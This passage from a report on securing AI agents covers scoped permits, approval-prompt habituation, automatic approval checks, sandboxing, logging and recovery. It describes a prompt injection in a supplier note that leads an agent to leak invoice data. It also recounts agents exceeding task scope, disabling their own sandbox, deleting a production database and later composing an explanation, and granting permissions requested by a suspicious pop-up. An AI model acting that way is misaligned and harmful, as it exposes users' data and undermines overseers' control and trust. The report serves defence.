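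*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) limits each permission to one exact action. For example, when an agent gets approval to take a test server out of service, a controller issues a signed permit that names the action and the server. The agent presents the permit to a gateway, which holds the credential. If the agent substitutes the name of the production server, the gateway refuses. If two copies of the agent present the permit at the same moment, only one succeeds. If the gateway's answer gets lost, the permit still counts as used, so the agent can't use it to repeat an action that may already have happened.

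He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permits, and each permit worked exactly once. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated target. They also included a deliberately permissive policy, under which KedgeFlow correctly authorised a harmful action. At PocketOS, a permit to delete only that volume would have stopped the agent from deleting anything else, but whoever issued it would still have needed to know that the volume held production data. He and Yu did not measure how much legitimate work KedgeFlow would block. If an answer is lost, the task could stay stuck until somebody establishes what happened.

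Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* has the most informative tests because they measure how much the limits hinder legitimate work as well as attacks. The table shows how the disruption to legitimate work varied by type of work for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the strict setting, the software refused every action that needed approval. In the other setting, the researcher simulated a person who approved these actions.

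| Simulated work | Tasks completed without limits | With limits and approvals | With limits, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Team chat | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

In the strict setting, the banking agent failed more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, while the travel agent failed few such tasks. Muruaga fixed programming faults and unworkable rules before these runs, so a company's agents could fail more tasks under its first attempt at writing such rules.

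Eighteen of 609 attacks still succeeded with the limits in place. In 14, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four succeeded because the rules did not forbid a particular combination of actions. On another benchmark, leaving one combination off the forbidden list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Harmful actions that worked on their own succeeded 60.4% of the time on that benchmark, because the agent was allowed to take them. An attacker can also read a file in one session and send it out in another, because the software keeps a separate history for each session.

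Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is modelled on passkeys, which replace a person's passwords with keys that stay in a device's hardware. A separate program holds the agent's keys, one per service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, determines which service a signature is for, so a fake website can't obtain one that works elsewhere. A person signs a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and when the permission ends. Riskier actions need a new approval, which the person can give on a phone. Any mandate the agent passes to a sub-agent can't allow more than the agent's own.

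Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper and contained the other two. These are judgements, because nobody has built the full system, and there are no error rates or measurements of blocked work. The strongest example is probably the Shai-Hulud worm, which used stolen publishing tokens to spread through software packages. If the keys could not leave the developer's machine and a human had to approve each release, the worm could not have published from elsewhere. But a developer who approves releases without reading them might approve a malicious one.

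### Can anybody foresee what a task needs?

All of these limits depend on somebody knowing in advance what the agent will need, which is hard when the task is open-ended. Noyan gives the example of an agent investigating a fault, which at first needs only the ticket. The ticket then points to a code repository, and the agent has to run the code to reproduce the fault. A model given only the original request can't predict these steps. It can grant too little access for the agent to finish the task, or so much that the agent has all the access the department is entitled to.

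Noyan's own results support the objection. In the first set of labels, 46 tasks needed something that the company's policy denied to the department concerned. Most of these were reasonable requests that the policy's author had not thought of, such as engineers reading email from outside. After changes to the policy, a new set of tasks produced three such conflicts. If the policy for a fictional company with six departments had this many gaps, a real company's policy will surely have more.

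But a company can rule out what an agent will never use without predicting everything it will. The agent investigating the fault may need code nobody thought of, but it doesn't need to send external email or delete a production database. Noyan similarly argues that an agent doesn't need to post to the company chat while debugging. Removing such permissions has little downside and prevents some of the worst outcomes.

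The remaining permissions can grow during the task. The agent starts with access to the ticket and requests access to the repository when it finds a reference to it there. Software can grant this automatically if the developer already has that access and the agent has no way to send data out. Once the agent has read private code, the software should refuse outside connections for the rest of the session, whatever reason the agent gives, because a sentence planted in the ticket could have supplied that reason. A person would then need to decide only the requests these rules don't cover.

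A company can test its rules on an agent before enforcing them. Noyan proposes an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps its usual permissions while the software records each action it would have refused. A few weeks of these records would show which rules block ordinary work and how often. The rules add no protection during the trial, so the company should run it where a mistake would do little harm.

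### What OWASP and NIST provide

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes separate risk lists for applications built on language models and for agentic applications. One of the ten risks on the agentic list is identity and privilege abuse, where an agent misuses credentials or rights it has inherited. Noyan cites excessive agency, a risk on the language-model list that covers agents with more permissions than they need.

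Muruaga, who contributes to OWASP, writes that the lists identify threats but do not define how to enforce limits while an agent runs. A company can use them to check whether it has considered a risk, but they aren't meant to define enforcement, so it has to look elsewhere for the right scope or lifetime of a token.

NIST's general guidance on zero trust already requires organisations to treat every user, device and program as untrusted by default, even inside their own network. Its work on agents is less advanced. The concept paper mentioned earlier explores how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to authorise them and trace their actions. NIST has since summarised the comments it received on it. In November 2026 Ganesan described the project as begun and cited only these two documents, so buyers apparently still have no finished NIST guidance for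 checking a vendor's claim that its agents run with least privilege.

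## What do approval prompts, isolation and logs add to narrow credentials?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent needs to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, and its credentials allow nothing else. But an instruction planted in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and email that to the auditor. Every step uses a right that the task requires, so narrower credentials would not have prevented the disclosure. A company therefore needs other ways to stop, contain, trace or undo such actions.

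### How often people refuse

An approval prompt makes the agent wait until a person allows an action, and people nearly always allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone prove little, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no data of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to prompts, so people guarding their own company's database would probably do better.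 Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. The decline looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Evidence from code review is more ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people declined. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but better code from the agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they did not directly measure its quality.

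In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

People outside the software industry also approve many of the actions an agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants who had to decide on every action allowed 40% of those seven. Some were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% of participants also let the agent read private messages.

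Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions to them when a request came up. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests that reached them. Overall, this group blocked less than the people who had no rules.

### What an approver needs to see

Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

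Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information in approval prompts. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
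| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version of the invoice prompt quotes "summary totals only", names the attachment and the auditor, and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, with the records available for the approver to open. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the difference between the last two versions could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half of the requests were harmful. They would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare.

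Good prompts also take time. If an agent asked about 200 actions a day and each took 33 seconds, its user would spend nearly two hours answering. With five requests a day, it would take less than three minutes. A company therefore has to reserve prompts for the actions that matter most:

- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data or paying an invoice.
- **Outward-facing actions**, such as emailing a customer or publishing a software package.
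- **Changes to rights**, such as creating a token, disabling a log or adding a colleague to a group. A new bank account for a supplier belongs here too, because it changes who can receive the company's money.

People seem willing to check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, as 76.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they did. The researchers recommend that prompts also show whether the user can reverse an action. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some of those rejections surely concern a plan's design rather than its danger.

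For everything else, a company can let users approve a group of similar actions, but the limits of the group matter. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. That button approved the whole tool, while the study's alternative limited each standing approval to a specific scope, such as one resource.

Software outside the agent has to enforce a person's answer to an approval prompt. He and Yu's design does this with permits that each name one exact action, and it ignores an agent's own claim that somebody approved. The agent also should not be able to approve the prompt itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models that operated phones through the screen and encountered a suspicious calendar pop-up asking for a permission. During a music task, three of the models never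 granted it. During a calendar task, the models granted it in 7 to 14 of 14 trials, depending on the model.

### Should software approve instead?

If people refuse so rarely, it may be better to let software decide. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, does this by using a separate model to compare each risky action with the user's messages. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced. The testers refused only six commands that the model would have allowed, so review by a tired person adds almost no protection against plainly dangerous commands.

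The check is much weaker when the request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope, partly because changes to files within the project never reached the check. It also stopped 31.9% of the acceptable actions it examined. In Anthropic's own test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

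Both results predate the August version, and nobody has given people the same ambiguous tasks, so the results don't show that a person would do better. But whoever wrote "clean up the old branches" knows which branches they meant. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still run. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production. It seems sensible to let software check every action and ask a person about the few that the company cannot undo.

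### Isolation

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which servers it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows a planted instruction. A company can also run the agent on a separate machine that contains only its current project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent that can read SSH keys can send them out. An agent without file limits can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

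The boundary also has to enclose the whole agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands it runs, but its file tools and MCP servers run directly on the developer's computer. Putting the entire program in a container or virtual machine isolates those too. Isolation does not change what the assistant sends to the AI provider, so a password file inside the sandbox can still end up in the model's input.

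Isolation adds work but can also save time. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, reports that Anthropic's internal tests of the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is an advantage only if the boundary is right. The extra computing time seems bearable, as one design in Rashidi's survey added less than 30% to the running time of most queries. Maintenance is the larger burden, since Anthropic says that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

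Most agents need some network access, so companies list the destinations agents may contact. Such a list usually restricts which server receives a request, not which account on that server, as Claude Cowork's upload to an attacker's account showed. A code host on the list, for example, stores strangers' projects as well as the company's. Even a download request sends text to the server, because it includes the name of the requested item. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

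A company can restrict these routes by sending all traffic through its own proxy, which accepts only the company's accounts, and by keeping an internal copy of approved software packages. The safest setting for the most sensitive work is no outside connection.

The agent must not be able to change these limits, as Cursor's assistant did when it switched off its own sandbox. He and Yu add that the check has to cover every route to the protected system, including remote sessions, sub-agents and tokens left on the machine. A gateway that blocks database deletion does not protect the database if the agent can find a key that works directly with the database's host.

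A sandbox's weaknesses matter less if the machine holds nothing worth stealing. A common and fair objection to sandboxes is that an agent in a tight enough one can't do its job, and that every exception weakens it. Sandboxes also have flaws of their own. Rashidi cites one in runc, which many containers depend on, that let a specially made container reach the host's files until runc's developers patched it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or sandbox with restricted outgoing connections and no access to home directories or cloud credentials. Willison (2026) agrees in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The separate release job described earlier can then publish the finished code.

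Isolation would not have protected the invoice rows, though. The auditor was a permitted recipient, and the agent needed the invoices.

### Logs that separate the agent from the person

Logs generally record what an agent does with delegated access under the employee's name, so an investigator can't easily tell the agent's actions from the employee's. In an interview for *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that each request carry both identities and that the logs show both.

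Names alone would not show what happened to the invoices. The table combines the fields that Hossain and colleagues, Patel, and He and Yu propose.

| Field | Entry for the invoice email | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Person and agent | The employee, and the agent acting for them | Who asked and who acted |
| Original request | Send "summary totals only" | What the employee had allowed |
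| Exact action | Email with this attachment to this auditor | What the agent did, regardless of its own description |
| Origin of the data | The attachment came from raw invoice rows | Whether a harmless-looking file held restricted data |
| Material read earlier | The invoices and the supplier's note | Where a planted instruction may have come from |
| Decision | Employee approved it, or a rule allowed it | Which safeguard let it through |
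| Outcome | Delivered, failed or unknown | Whether the company has to act |

If the auditor asks why the attachment contains thousands of invoice rows, the security team can find the email by its recipient and time, and see that the agent sent it after the employee clicked "approve". The record of the attachment's origin shows which step copied the raw rows. That step contradicts the original request, so the team checks what the agent read beforehand and finds the supplier's note. They then search for every other session that read the note and check what those agents sent. An ordinary mail log would have shown only that the employee emailed a file to the auditor, and the team might have blamed the employee.

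The order of events doesn't prove that the note caused the copying. Asking the agent wouldn't settle it either, because the agent composes its explanation afterwards, as happened at PocketOS. The team could rerun the task several times on test data, with and without the note, and compare the results.

If agents pass work to each other, the record has to list every agent involved, as in the delegation chain described earlier. Tallam also wants records that reveal tampering. The simplest precaution is to store them where the agent can't edit or delete them.

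Software can use logs to stop an action before it runs, as well as to describe damage afterwards. This matters because an intruder's agent can begin stealing data within five minutes. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instruction. With one small model, harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 attack runs instead of 52, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. Each check took about 24 milliseconds. When some records were missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%. The completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell to 76.7%, because the monitor blocked whatever it could not verify.

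Detailed logs are a risk because they can contain the invoice rows, customer names and passwords that the company wants to protect. Recording references to files instead of their contents reduces the risk, although investigators then need access to the files.

### Recovery

An agent with permission to delete a database should not have permission to delete its backups. At PocketOS, one request removed the database and made the customer's backups unavailable. A company can prevent this by keeping copies in a separate account whose credentials never appear on a machine where an agent runs, with a waiting period before any deletion takes effect. It also has to restore a copy periodically to find out whether the backup works and how much recent data it lacks.

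Recovery can be almost immediate for files in a sandbox. Rashidi describes a system that saves and restores an agent's working state within milliseconds by storing only what changed. Another design groups an agent's actions so it can reverse them together, and the reversal worked every time in its developers' own tests. However, restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a bank transfer.

A misbehaving agent is easiest to stop if it has its own identity. Closing the chat window may leave its tokens working and its sub-agents running. A useful drill is to give a test agent the same kinds of access as a real one, revoke all of it, and then try every old credential to see whether any still works. Cline found that one did after it had deleted the wrong token. The drill also shows how long revocation takes, which may be all night if it needs an administrator who is asleep.

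After a theft, the company has to replace every secret that the agent could have read, not only those it is known to have used. The team first isolates or rebuilds the machine, because the attacker's program would collect the new secrets too if it were still there. It then issues new secrets, moves each service to them, cancels the old ones, and tests that they fail. It must also cancel tokens that the attacker obtained with the old secrets, because these may remain valid after the secrets are cancelled. Finally, it has to search the stolen files for further passwords, as the Drift attackers did.

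Replacing every key can interrupt work, because some forgotten program usually depends on an old key and fails when that key is revoked. This may partly explain why companies leave exposed secrets active for years. An up-to-date list of which service uses which key speeds up replacement, and using short-lived credentials leaves fewer keys to replace.

Recovery can't replace prevention, because it can't make leaked data secret again or guarantee the return of a payment. But actions that are easy to undo need less prevention. If a developer can restore a changed file in seconds, the agent doesn't have to ask before editing it, and the developer has more attention left for the release.

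### Where each safeguard helps most

Approval matters most for procurement, because payments are hard to recover and few enough for a person to check. Isolation suits coding assistants best, because they run strangers' code beside valuable keys but can do much of their work without those keys. Logs are most useful for SOC assistants, because a wrongly closed alert causes no visible damage and may otherwise go unnoticed. Recovery helps coding assistants most, because a company can restore databases and files and replace secrets. For copilots, none of these four controls replaces a review of who can open which files.

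| Safeguard | Copilots in office software | AI software developers | Security and operations assistants | Procurement agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Before a message leaves the company or a connector changes records | Before a release, a deletion or a change to production | Before a change to firewall, DNS or account settings | **Most useful here:** before a new payee, changed bank details or a large payment |
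| Isolation and destination lists | Mostly the vendor's task; blocks automatic requests to outside servers | **Most useful here:** a separate machine without ambient credentials | Reading tools only, with a fixed list of lookup services | A separate session for each supplier, with no access to rival bids |
| Logs | Show whether the employee or the copilot opened a file | Link a change or release to the text the agent had read | **Most useful here:** show who or what closed an alert, and on what evidence | Link each payment to a request, an order and an approval |
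| Recovery | Restores altered files, but not confidentiality | **Most useful here:** restores data and replaces exposed secrets | Reconnects isolated computers and restores settings | Reverses some card payments, but few completed transfers |
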